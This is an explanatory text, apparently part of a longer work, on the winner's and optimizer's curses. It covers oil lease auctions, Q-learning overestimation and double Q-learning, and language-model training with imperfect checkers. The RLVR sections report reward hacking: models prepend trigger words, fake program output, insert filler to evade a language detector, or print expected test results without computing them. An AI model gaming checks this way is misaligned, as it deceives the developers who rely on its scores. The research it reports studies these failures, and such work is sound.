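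An interim report in 1979 had put the average return at 9.45% a year before tax. The final figure, with newer data and higher forecasts of energy prices, was 11.43%, compared with 19.81% for US manufacturing companies. Raising the forecast prices by half increased the return only to 12.96%. If the companies had valued the leases correctly and required a 20% return, they would have bid about $658,000 per lease, instead of the average of $2.23 million they paid.

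Returns were also lower where more companies bid. Leases with one bidder returned 13.37%, while those with five or more returned 10.00%. Mead and colleagues also examined 271 leases that Louisiana had sold in 1945–1948, which drew an average of only 1.4 bids each and returned 18.98%. With the winning bids left out of the costs, the earlier leases returned 19.50% and the later ones 19.10%. The later leases' low average return was therefore apparently due to higher winning bids rather than worse geology.

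This is good evidence that companies paid too much for their leases to earn the returns that manufacturing did, but weaker evidence that they fell for the winner's curse. If every company had expected oil prices to rise, all the bids would have been too high, and Mead and colleagues suggest that disappointed expectations of this kind may explain the low returns. (Prices did rise steeply in the 1970s, but few bidders can have foreseen that.) The oil industry also had a motive to claim there was a curse, since all the companies would gain at the government's expense if the claim persuaded them to bid less. Kagel and Levin mention this as a simpler explanation for the claims, and Capen recalls that his research vice president recognized publication as "legalized collusion".

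### Whether companies allowed for the curse

A sharper test compares companies' bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, found that profits on tracts in new areas fell as the number of bidders rose, and were negative on average with seven or more. This pattern could arise even if companies allowed correctly for the winner's curse on average, because they did not know how many rivals would bid on a given tract. A company that allowed for the usual number would pay too much when unusually many bid and too little when few did.

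They also calculated how each of 18 frequent bidders would have fared if it had scaled all its bids up or down and its rivals' bids had stayed the same. Thaler reports that 12 of them would have earned more by bidding less. Texaco would have earned the most by bidding 15% of what it actually bid. These calculations use hindsight, so luck accounts for some of the differences.

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, designed a test that deals with the uncertainty about rivals. They studied 1,260 tracts in unexplored areas that received bids between 1954 and 1970. They valued each tract from its production through 1991, using oil and gas prices at the time of the sale, and subtracted royalties and drilling costs. Their tests covered the bids of the 12 most active companies and consortia. They measured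 competition by counting how many of these had bid on the tract or nearby, since a company interested in an area was a possible rival even if it did not bid on that tract.

Some economists use "winner's curse" for the fall in a tract's expected value that comes with winning it, and others for the failure to allow for that fall. Hendricks and colleagues measured the fall by comparing, at each level of bid, the average value of all the tracts that drew such a bid with the average value of those that such a bid won. The tracts won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million where there were six or fewer potential bidders and $6.13 million where there were more, in 1982 dollars. The theory predicts both the fall and its increase with competition.

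Most of the companies had allowed for the curse. At every level, their bids as a group were below the average value of the tracts they won. Average profits were about the same on both kinds of tract, whereas companies that ignored the curse should have earned much less on the more competitive ones. Texaco was again an exception. Its bids exceeded even the average value of all the tracts it bid on, won or lost.

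Hendricks and colleagues then asked whether the bids were low enough. Suppose a company raises its bid b by one dollar. It pays a dollar more whenever it would have won anyway, which has probability G. It also wins a few more tracts, on which its best rival bid almost exactly b. If g is the probability density of the best rival bid at b, and w the expected value of a tract on which the two are tied, the gain is g(w − b). At the best bid the cost and the gain are equal, so

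w = b + G/g.

The right-hand side depends only on bids, and w can be estimated from the actual value of such tracts. On the more competitive tracts, the two sides agreed for most bids, though not for the lowest and highest. On the less competitive tracts, companies that made large bids seem to have overestimated the tracts' value. A model in which companies ignored that winning is bad news about a tract's value failed on both kinds of tract. These results are strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry was naive, especially since all the auctions took place before Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their paper. How closely the two sides match is less certain, because differences between tracts that bidders could see and the researchers could not might make the two sides differ even when bidding is optimal.

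The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they judge the leases against different rates of return. Hendricks and colleagues discounted future income at 5% a year after inflation and found that the average tract earned $10.5 million before subtracting the winning bid of $6.2 million. Their profit figures leave out the cost of surveys and bid preparation. Mead and colleagues measured the leases against a return of about 20%. By their figures, the leases were worth more than the companies paid the government if future income is discounted at 10%, but less if it is discounted at 15%. Companies could therefore allow for the winner's curse and still make a poor investment by the standards of manufacturing.

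### Auctions in the laboratory

Experimenters know the true value of what they sell, so they can tell whether a winner has paid too much. In a study that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winners bid $10.01 on average, about $2 more than the jar was worth.

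Practice helps only partly. Kagel and Levin ran repeated auctions of the kind worked through above, showing bidders all the results after each round. In the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90, and 40% of them went bankrupt. More experienced bidders made $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four but lost $0.54 in groups of six or seven. They had learned to bid cautiously against a few rivals but bid higher when they faced more. In a similar experiment, construction company managers who bid for contracts professionally did no better than students. The researchers who ran it thought the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that did not carry over to the laboratory.

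### When the other side knows more

The bidders discussed so far had equally good information. On tracts next to a known deposit, companies that already held the neighbouring leases knew more than the other bidders. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that these companies earned high returns, while outsiders made no profit on average from the tracts they won. Outsiders tended to win the worse tracts, because those on which no informed company bid were much less profitable.

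A problem devised by Samuelson and Bazerman is an extreme case of this. A buyer makes an offer for a company whose shares are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the present owner, and are worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he accepts any offer that is at least as high. The shares are worth $75 to the buyer on average, but an offer of $60 loses money on average, because the owner accepts it only if the shares are worth $60 or less to him. The shares he sells at that price are worth an average of $30 to him and $45 to the buyer. In the same way, if the owner accepts an offer of B, for any B up to $100, the shares are worth an average of ¾B to the buyer, who therefore loses a quarter of the price on average.

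The buyer's best offer is zero, even though the buyer's estimate is unbiased and there is always some price at which the sale would benefit both sides. More than 90% of people who tried the problem offered more than zero, and most offered between $50 and $75. When 69 business students played it 20 times for money, seeing the result each time, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

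## Q-learning, which learns from its own highest estimates

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An oil company pays once for overestimating a tract, but an overestimate in Q-learning can do harm many times, because the program learns from its own estimates and an error in one carries over into the next.

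Take a program that steers a robot toward a goal. For each state s (here, the robot's position) and each action a, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes that action and does as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, since each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99. When the robot takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the program computes a target,

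r + γ · max Q(s′, b),

where the maximum is over all the actions b available in s′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward this target. The program doesn't have to wait to see how the journey ends, because the highest estimate at s′ stands in for all the reward still to come. It can therefore learn from any single step, including steps it recorded long ago, but its targets inherit the errors in its estimates.

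### How chance errors become an upward bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what these errors do to the target. Suppose that s′ has n equally good actions, and that the errors in their estimates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is too high on average by

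e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

A bidder in the auction example had to lower its estimate by this same amount to break even. If e = 1 and n = 9, the maximum is too high by 0.8, so each update contains a small optimizer's curse, usually called maximization bias.

The bias is smaller when the actions differ in value. If the best action is worth more than every other action by over 2e, it always has the highest estimate, and its error averages zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games, where few are.

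They also warned that real errors are seldom independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, later showed that a bias can arise even when errors are not independent. If m equally good actions have errors that add up to zero, and the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This minimum occurs when one estimate is far too low and the rest are all slightly too high. With nine actions and errors of the same typical size as before (C = 1/3), the minimum is about 0.2.

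### How the bias travels backward

An inflated maximum raises the estimate for the previous state, which then enters the target for the state before that. Suppose every state has nine equally good actions with fresh errors between −1 and 1, and let B be the average amount by which the target is too high. The estimates at the next state are already too high by that state's B, and taking the maximum adds another 0.8, so

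B = 0.99 × (B at the next state + 0.8).

If the final state's value is known exactly, B is 0.79 one step before it, 1.58 two steps before it and about 50 a hundred steps before it. B levels off where B = 0.99 × (B + 0.8), which gives 0.99 × 0.8/0.01 = 79.2. This is a worst case, because it requires the full bias to recur at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit would be 7.2.

This bias can affect the robot's choices because it grows with distance from the goal, whereas an equal bias in every estimate would leave them unchanged. Discounting is supposed to make distant positions look worse than near ones, but the bias raises their estimates. For a goal worth 1, Thrun and Schwartz showed that distant positions look better than near ones if γ(1 + c) > 1, where γ is the discount factor and c is the bias in the maximum. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.067, so Q-learning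 should fail if γ is above about 0.94. Even if the program has learned every value on the path except the first, their analysis shows that a path of 60 steps with five actions per step requires errors below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward.

They tested this with a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. Their most successful method failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest they tried. In a less successful version that used a neural network, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

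### A roulette player who never leaves

Ordinary luck has the same effect as the function-fitting errors that Thrun and Schwartz blamed. Hado van Hasselt's 2010 paper *Double Q-learning* applied Q-learning to roulette. The player can make any of 170 bets of $1, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing more to win or lose. Walking away immediately is best. Each trial updated the estimates for all 171 options, with a discount factor of 0.95.

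After 100,000 trials, the program valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. By then the estimates were so close together that taking the maximum added little new bias. Most of the excess must have come from early trials, when a few lucky wins inflated the estimates for some bets, and the targets then raised the estimates for all the others. The excess faded slowly because the nth trial had a weight of only 1/n. At that pace, halving the estimates would take more than 400,000 times as many trials. A learning rate that falls more slowly, as 1/n^0.8, brought them down to between $9.58 and $9.64, which is still far too high.

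Q-learning converges to the correct values in a problem like this, given unlimited trials and suitable learning rates. But a player who followed the estimates reached so far would never stop betting, and would lose about $1.06 after discounting. A player who chose among the 171 options at random would lose about $0.95, because a random choice occasionally means walking away. Learning from unbiased samples of each bet's value was therefore unsafe even by the weakest test, which is doing at least as well as chance.

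### Using a second set of estimates to value the winner

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and use each new experience to update one of them, chosen at random. When the program updates A, it uses A to find the action with the highest estimate in the next state but takes that action's value from B. When it updates B, it swaps their roles.

Let c be the action with the highest estimate in A, and b the action that is truly best. The errors in B had no influence on the choice of c, so B's estimate of c averages c's true value:

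E[B's estimate of c] = E[V_c] ≤ V_b.

This removes the overestimation. But V_c is lower than V_b whenever A picks the wrong action, so B's figure is too low, on average, as an estimate of what the best action is worth. The shortfall is exactly the average regret. The three projects worth −Δ, 0 and Δ from the earlier example show how the two methods compare, if every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1:

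| Gap Δ | Error in the best option's value, one set of estimates | Error with a second, independent set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.51 | −0.27 |
| 1.0 | +0.22 | −0.32 |
| 2.0 | +0.05 | −0.16 |

The double estimator is exactly right when the options are equally good, which is when the single estimator does worst. When the options clearly differ, the single estimator is more accurate. The table also overstates the double estimator's accuracy, because it doesn't account for the extra noise from splitting the same data between two sets.

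In roulette, where the bets are nearly identical, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than ordinary Q-learning and did not noticeably underestimate them. Van Hasselt also tried a small grid in which every step before the goal gave a random reward of −12 or +10. After 10,000 steps, double Q-learning had found clearly better routes than ordinary Q-learning, although its estimate for the starting position was not much more accurate.

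### What fresh evaluation can and cannot fix

The same remedy works outside Q-learning. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring option on one set of data can measure it again on another, and the second measurement will be right on average if its errors are independent of those in the first. This removes the overestimate but doesn't change which option was picked, even if luck put the wrong one first.

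Researchers face this problem when they tune their own learning programs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a common procedure in which they try many settings with, say, 10 runs each, and then run the top scorer 100 more times with new random seeds. The average of the new runs is an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting. But the researchers may have chosen the wrong setting based on only 10 runs, so the average tends to understate what the program could achieve with the best one. The narrow error bars from 100 runs don't reflect that uncertainty. The procedure is still much better than reporting the highest score from the first round. It stops working if the researchers retest several settings and report whichever does best the second time, because they are selecting on the new errors too.

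Double Q-learning can improve choices as well as estimates. At every update, the second set's estimate of the highest-rated action becomes part of the target for an earlier state, so it affects which actions the program later prefers there. When a company re-estimates a project after funding it, the new estimate can improve the company's choice only if it can still cancel the project.

### Overestimation in deep reinforcement learning

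For large problems, programs store their estimates in a neural network instead of a table. The best-known early example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen. Van Hasselt and colleagues found in 2015 that DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the rewards it went on to collect. In two games with extreme overestimates, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Their version, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. This made the estimates more accurate and raised scores in several games.

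But an older copy shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated in all but one. They then trained two sets of estimates that learn from each other, as in the 2010 method, but share most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and improved play in 47. The typical score, measured relative to human players, rose by 31%.

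Making the two sets more independent did not help further. With entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low and the improvement over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each of those networks its own data lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse. Two networks that share nothing must each learn from less. These results also show that accurate estimates are different from good choices, much as Smith and Winkler's corrected figures show that being disappointed by a choice is different from having chosen wrongly.

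Some inflation starts because the network treats similar states alike, rather than because of chance errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action in the current state, which also raises it in the similar next state. The same action then tends to have the highest estimate in the next state, which raises the target again. In the Atari game *Alien*, they found that the action just taken was unusually often the highest-rated next action too. If the loop ran unchecked on one repeated step with reward r, the estimate would approach r/(1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. A second network that generalized in the same way would probably share this error, so double estimation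 may offer little protection.

### Long chains of estimates

Much recent work tries to shorten the chain of estimates instead of correcting each maximum. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows why the chain's length matters. For a fixed sequence of actions without discounting, the error in the first estimate equals the sum of the one-step errors along the sequence, where a one-step error is the difference between an estimate and its target. If the one-step errors are independent and average zero, their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, but if they are biased in the same direction, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over 4,096 steps, one-step errors of about 0.1 would put the first estimate off by about 6 if they were independent and averaged zero, and by about 410 if they all had the same sign. Training minimizes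 the one-step errors, so a program can appear to have learned well while its early estimates are badly wrong.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, observed this in a task where a program must learn a long sequence of correct actions. They compared ordinary DQN with a version whose targets add up the actual rewards over 64 steps before using an estimate. The two versions had similar one-step errors, but ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and its performance fell faster as the sequence got longer. A larger network did little to help. They also tested four standard methods, not all of which use Q-learning, on four difficult simulated robotics tasks. None of the methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion recorded steps.

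Longer targets reduce the number of times a program relies on its own estimates. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), targets that span h steps reduce the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ^h). In the worked example with nine actions, targets spanning ten steps would lower the limit from 79 to about 7.6. But a recorded sequence may include poor actions, whose rewards make the target too low. Xu and colleagues' method therefore extends a target through a recorded action only if the program rates that action at least as highly as the alternatives it samples. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) instead penalizes estimates that are inconsistent with rewards observed over longer stretches. It reached 75.7% success on a set of long maze tasks, none of which ordinary one-step learning could solve.

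Most reinforcement learning for language models avoids this chain. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that the default methods don't use a learned value function, and that the others use one only to reduce random variation in training. These methods make an answer more or less likely according to the score it received, so they don't build targets from the highest of their own estimates. Errors in the score can still push training in the wrong direction.

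## Training a language model with a checker that makes mistakes

When developers train language models on mathematics and programming problems, they often replace the learned reward model with an automatic checker, which gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. The checker might compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or ask another language model for a verdict. Developers call this training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

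Checkers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these mistakes and their effects. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

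### Why an unreliable checker can still teach

Suppose a checker accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Let V be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let U be the checker's mark. If mistakes are random, meaning that they depend on nothing but chance and whether the answer is correct, then

E[U | V] = b + (a − b)V.

This signal is biased, because correct answers get an average mark of a instead of 1 and wrong ones get b instead of 0. But training depends only on how answers compare. In the most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a share p of the answers are correct, the average mark is b + (a − b)p. On average, a correct answer scores (a − b)(1 − p) above that, and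 a wrong one scores (a − b)p below it. With a perfect checker, these gaps would be 1 − p and p, so random mistakes multiply the average signal by a − b.

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the signal is a − b = 0.7 times its full size. When half the answers are correct, the correct ones score 0.35 above average instead of 0.5. Training still moves in the right direction but needs about 1.4 times as many steps. For the two MATH-500 checkers, a − b is about 0.90 and 0.50. If a equals b, the average signal is zero, and if a is smaller than b, training makes wrong answers more common.

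GRPO also divides the marks by their standard deviation within the group, so the slowdown depends on the share of answers that are correct. When 99% are correct, a perfect checker's marks hardly differ, and the division gives the rare wrong answer a large weight. With the imperfect checker, most of the variation comes from the checker's mistakes, and learning is about 4.4 times slower than with a perfect one.

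In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the a − b condition for GRPO. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs while they randomly flipped some of the checker's verdicts. They averaged five runs for each checker and measured accuracy on 594 separate problems, of which the model solved 12.8% before training.

| Accepts correct answers (a) | Accepts wrong answers (b) | a − b | Solved after training |
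|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The checker with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 produced 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for a perfect checker. In theory, any checker with a above b should eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect one, unless a KL penalty holds the model back. The experiments stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't settle this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* disputes the prediction. In its tests of two smaller Qwen models on school mathematics, drawing more answers per question brought sharply diminishing returns and never closed the accuracy gap. Rejecting correct answers also did more harm than accepting wrong ones, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found.

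### Fresh mistakes

Random mistakes do little lasting harm if the checker makes them independently each time it marks an answer. If a correct answer comes up 100 times and a = 0.9, its average mark will usually be within 0.06 of 0.9. But a reward model or a set of tests usually repeats its mistake whenever it marks the same answer, so all 100 marks would be wrong. Most experiments on noise, however, have used independent mistakes.

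Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. They reversed every test result in a random share of the groups, and redrew the errors whenever a problem came up again. Accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of normal when they reversed up to 20% of groups and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially when they reversed 40% or more. They did only a few training runs at each setting and the results varied, so the loss at 20% could have been as large as 2.9 points.

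Reversing the checker's results for individual answers at a rate of 10% lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for reversing whole groups at the same rate, although few runs support the comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation helps explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are correct, they get equal marks and training on them changes nothing, even if the checker reverses them all. If it wrongly rejects just one, that answer's mark is 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average.

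Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Random flips at a 30% rate still leave a − b at 0.4, so the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

If a and b are known, a developer can replace the mark U with (U − b)/(a − b), which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. This makes the signal unbiased but magnifies its noise, especially when a − b is small. The correction has to come after GRPO's own rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proposes a method of this kind that first estimates how often the rewards flip. Gupta and Joshi report that it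 improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with real reward models. Another method estimates only how often the checker rejects correct answers, by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small second checker. With real checkers, it raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### How a rare mistake can take over

A small systematic error can do more harm than a large random one. Suppose the checker still accepts correct answers 90% of the time and most wrong ones 20% of the time, but always accepts one kind of wrong answer, such as a program that prints the expected test results without computing them. At the start of training, half of all answers are correct and 0.1% are of this kind. These answers raise b, the fraction of wrong answers accepted, only from 0.2 to 0.2016, so anyone measuring the checker's average error rate would hardly notice them.

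In a simple model of training, each round multiplies every kind of answer's share by e^r, where r is its average mark, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After t rounds, the ratio of always-accepted wrong answers to correct ones is

(0.001/0.5) × e^((1 − 0.9)t) = 0.002 × e^(0.1t).

It reaches 1 when t = log(500)/0.1, or about 62 rounds.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 62 | 100 |
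|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| Always-accepted wrong answers | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 49.6% | 97.8% |
| Other wrong answers | 49.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average mark | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

For ten rounds training looks like a complete success, and the average mark keeps rising even as the correct answers disappear.

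The bad answers take over only because no correct answer can average more than 0.9. Suppose instead that the checker always rejects one format, which a tenth of the correct answers use, and always accepts correct answers in any other format. The model can then switch to an accepted format and average 1, so training never favors the bad answers over correct answers in that format.

Exponential growth is a simplification. Rad and colleagues derive it for training in which a KL penalty limits how far each step moves from the previous policy. In their model of plain GRPO, how fast a kind of answer spreads also depends on how common it already is, so a rare one spreads much more slowly and may become rarer at first.

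### Mistakes that models learned

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic mistakes in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with an accurate checker gave 85.6% accuracy. In one set of experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of ordinary working. Once every answer earned full marks, the model had nothing more to learn from the checker, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

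The result depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rare triggers that appeared with wrong answers usually faded, unlike the rare mistake in the calculation above. One likely reason is that this checker accepted every correct answer, so a wrong answer with the trigger could never score higher than a correct one.

The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right one halved the range and reduced the initial errors, but led to worse results, especially for the model OLMo3-7B. A checker that rejected every answer in English rejected almost everything at first, but this only delayed learning. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B got past the language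 detector by inserting repetitive English words.

Occasional access to a perfect checker helped. With a perfect checker on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using one on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct working.

Some real checkers have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, stock openings could fool the language model acting as judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a standard set of programming tests that accept some faulty programs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the problem did not grow over 800 steps of training, and accuracy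 on separate problems was unaffected.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong entry in an answer key stays wrong every time the model attempts the question. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that the effect of the wrong entry depends on whether the model ever gives the listed answer. If it never does, all its answers score zero and it learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the wrong answer.

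*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested the second case on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the model's own wrong answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model lost an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong and 9.8 points when all of it was. Earlier work had found much smaller losses with a supposedly all-wrong key, but Zhu and Kang rechecked that key and found that at least 16.4% of its entries were right. They also corrected a set of 600 database questions written by people, 372 of which had errors. Models trained on the original set were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

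Some models can learn a wrong answer key almost as easily as a right one. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama models trained on mathematics earned nearly the same training reward no matter how much of the answer key was wrong, but did worse on separate tests when at least half of it was wrong.

Correcting for average error rates did not help in Zhu and Kang's tests, because the checker's mistakes depended on the question. Yang and colleagues replace an answer in the answer key with the model's own most common answer if that answer stays the same over time and becomes more frequent. They trained Qwen3-4B with half of the key replaced by answers it would practically never give. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8% before training, 36.1% after training without their method, and 44.9% after training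 with it. The method works only where the model tends toward the right answer by itself, so it could entrench an error that the model makes consistently.

### Gains from random rewards

If a checker decides by coin toss, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so training should teach the model nothing. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Accurate rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from random rewards.

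Shao and colleagues blame a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far training can push the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in one update. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases for likely tokens but no increases, which strengthens the model's existing habits. The share of the Qwen model's answers that showed one such habit, reasoning in code without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. The a − b calculation leaves out this effect because it assumes updates too small for the limits to matter.

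Others suspect that the test problems were already in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on uninformative rewards activates memorized answers. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on a 2025 competition.

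A third explanation, in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. This cannot fully explain the results, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of OLMo 2 learned different things even when given the same answers with the same random rewards. The dispute also affects the evidence on noisy checkers, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. A higher benchmark score does not by itself show that the checker was informative.

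### A legal model rewarded for its style

A reward unrelated to correctness can also do harm if a model can learn what earns it. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward counted citations, legal terms and words, and took no account of whether the answer was right. They reported three early checkpoints from the 476 steps of training:

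| Training step | 15 | 30 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.35 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| Accuracy on 84 held-out questions | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.333 |
| KL divergence | 0.0009 | 0.0020 | 0.0073 |

The fall from 42 correct answers to 28 is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from a single training run and random sampling of the answers adds noise. But a larger test on 320 questions clearly shows a decline, with accuracy falling from 0.500 before training to 0.072 at the end.

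The model may not have become worse at law. An answer counted as wrong if it lacked a final line stating yes or no, and the share with that line fell from 90% to 11%. Of the 35 or so answers that still had it, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training. The reward encouraged answers of up to about 308 words, but the software cut them off at 256 tokens, a shorter limit. The longer answers may have been cut off before the verdict, and Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet distinguish this from the model learning to avoid a verdict.

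The KL figures are far below the 1.4 nats for choosing the best of ten answers, but they may be per token, which is how GRPO software commonly reports KL. If so, the divergence at step 45 would be about 1 nat over an answer of 136 tokens, the average length early in training.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the verdict first and capping the reward for length. Adding a reward for correctness would also help, but a small one might not be enough. A bare correct answer would score about −1.1 for style, while the model's answers averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training, so the reward for correctness would have to exceed roughly 2 to make the bare answer competitive.

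## Picking the best of n answers when errors are independent of quality

Training can teach a language model to produce whatever a faulty checker overrates. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so it can pick an overrated answer only if the model happens to write one. In the simplest case, the error in a score is independent of the answer's quality, so excellent and terrible answers are equally likely to be overrated by any given amount.

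Suppose quality and error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer's expected quality is then half its score, by the shrinkage formula from the investment example.

| Answers drawn (n) | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the winner | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Average quality of the winner | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
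| Average quality of the best answer | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The gap between the winner's score and its quality grows from 1.8 to 4.0, so the score becomes an increasingly misleading forecast of quality. The winner's quality still keeps rising, though each hundredfold increase in n adds less than the one before (0.9, then 0.7, then 0.6). Further selection therefore takes many more answers for each gain, but it never makes the winner worse.

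All three rows depend on the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The bound √(2 log n) is a common approximation, but DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it unless n is enormous. For 10,000 draws it gives 4.29, while the correct average is 3.85. They instead use the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n, which gives 3.86.

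### Why the tails matter

An answer can get an extreme score through high quality, a large error or some of each. Suppose quality and error are both standard normal, with density proportional to exp(−x²/2), and an answer scores 6. The joint density is proportional to exp(−9) for a quality of 3 and an error of 3, compared with exp(−18) for a quality of 0 and an error of 6. The even split is about 8,000 times as likely, so a very high score is good evidence of quality.

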